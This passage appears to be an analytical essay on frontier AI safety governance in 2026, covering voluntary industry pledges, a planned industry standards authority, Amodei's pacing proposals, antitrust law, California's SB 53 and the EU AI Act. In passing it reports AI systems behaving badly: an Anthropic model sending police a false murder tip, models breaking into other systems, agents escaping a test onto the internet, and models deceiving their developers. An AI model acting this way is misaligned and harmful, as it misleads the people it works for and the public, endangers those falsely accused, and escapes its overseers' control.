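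The history of safety frameworks partly supports him. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. But the practice of relaxing safeguards when a rival does has also spread, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now allow for it.

Access for outside evaluators is a more recent test. In September 2026 Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and by November OpenAI had given access to four organisations, though on tighter terms. OpenAI had its own reasons to do this after the Hugging Face attack, so its decision can't be credited entirely to Anthropic.

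Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as more carefully, and that even Anthropic's own standard of care is far too low. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. This last point seems the best objection to the strategy, because it separates the case for being careful from the case for being first.

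### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, after a meeting at the White House, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page pact called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must have four layers of control:

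1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

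This is close to the three lines of defense that banks use, with a board committee on top. The committee may be the most useful part, because directors can't act on warnings that never reach them. But a committee that only receives reports has less power than OpenAI's safety committee, which can already halt a release. At Meta, the committee would also be part of a board that Zuckerberg can replace with his own votes.

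Trump called the pact "morally binding", and in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the finished job. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs a Harvard centre on internet and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the danger.

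Within about three weeks, the government had moved away from a purely voluntary system. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, the White House declared that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a statement that this duty was "not optional".

The companies have kept signing pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). In the two-company example, a pledge helps only if it makes each company more confident that the other will wait, and a pledge that either can ignore without consequence gives them little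 reason for that confidence.

### A regulator run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted the government involved. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that a draft executive order to create a joint public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

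The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work, though some planners doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

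Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies are basing the authority on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, but have not said what enforcement powers it would have. The plan is weaker than FINRA because no AI developer would have to join the authority or stay in it. American law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, so that round would leave out some of the companies most likely to depart from the shared standards.

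Some people in the industry have the opposite fear, that three market leaders will write standards their smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei wants the government to do what companies can't do by agreement. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, and that the United States then seek an understanding with China. The evaluators come first because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Researchers can learn something from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be useful.

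His November essay outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider control over the pace of development. The speed limit, the most original element, would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or a release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

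Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors. The gap also roughly fits the two-company example, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the announcement, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day.

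Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. In September he had challenged companies by saying they don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves. From the other side of politics, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes regulation but doubts that the leading company should set the pace of development for everyone.

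The suspicion is reasonable. A general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead, and a company worth over a trillion dollars can pay for audits that a start-up can't. But two details of Amodei's plan count against it. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. A company seeking to protect itself through regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Sacks is right that each company could slow down alone, and Anthropic has done so a little. But the example shows why even a company that sincerely wants to wait might ask for a rule that binds its rivals.

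Amodei's rivals have asked for rules too. By August 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan, and all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have (The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the three companies again called for strict limits, all on a single day around the start of December. Microsoft goes further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), asking for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release.

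A law binding every American company would still not bind Chinese ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, resuming slowly only if China refused. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. This is the same disagreement as the one about companies, except that it concerns countries, which no higher authority can fine.

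### The antitrust problem

Companies A and B could solve their problem by signing a contract to wait, but that would be legally risky under American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay products could easily count as one. Good intentions are unlikely to protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful.

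On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

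The subscribers may find their case hard to prove. American law generally lets companies copy each other's decisions without an agreement to do so, and lets them lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. Speeches in favour of a slowdown look more like lobbying than an agreement. But the lawsuit gives every developer's lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with rivals, as A and B would need to do.

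In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test methods or warn each other about incidents. It probably would not protect an agreement to hold back products, so a common delay would need a law imposing it.

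The planned Standards Authority has its own legal risk. Courts usually tolerate private safety standards, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld the damages that a maker of plastic electrical conduit had won from a steel competitor. Steel producers had packed a standards meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. A developer of open models could bring a similar case if the authority's founders wrote the standards to exclude it.

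### What binding law now requires

The United States has no federal law on how frontier developers must govern themselves. Trump opposes one, and Congress is at an impasse. By August 2026 three states had passed laws on safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The first was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

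The EU's AI Act (2024) makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how they can do this. A company that doesn't sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

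| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | Duties since August 2, 2025 (2027 for older models); fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Safety framework | The developer must publish one and follow it | Signatories of the code must write one and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Board | Directors must hear about staff disclosures at least quarterly; no committee required | The code calls for oversight by a board committee or another independent body |
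| Reporting incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | Protection under the EU's whistleblower directive since August 2, 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

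SB 53 regulates a company's honesty more than its level of risk. The developer's framework must explain how it sets thresholds, decides on releases, uses outside assessors and makes sure staff follow the rules, but the law does not say how strict any of this has to be. The law also requires quarterly reports to directors, which is a small but useful duty because it brings employees' warnings to the board even when managers might prefer to withhold them. If an employee accuses a director, the company need not share the report with that director.

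California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not count. But the law does cover models that a company uses only internally, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks those models pose. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies when agents escape from a test onto the internet.

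In the harder version of the two-company race, a company gains $2 billion by releasing before a rival that waits, and neither fine would be certain to deter it. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, and the European maximum for a company with $50 billion of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, which is a greater threat because the company would lose the sales that made an early release worthwhile.

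In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. But a law that enforces whatever each company has promised rewards the company that promises least. ARI would have the federal government hold every developer's framework to minimum standards, so that nobody could gain an advantage by writing a weaker one. It also complains that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Such interventions can stop a dangerous model, but a developer deciding whether to wait cannot tell from them whether its rivals will have to wait too.
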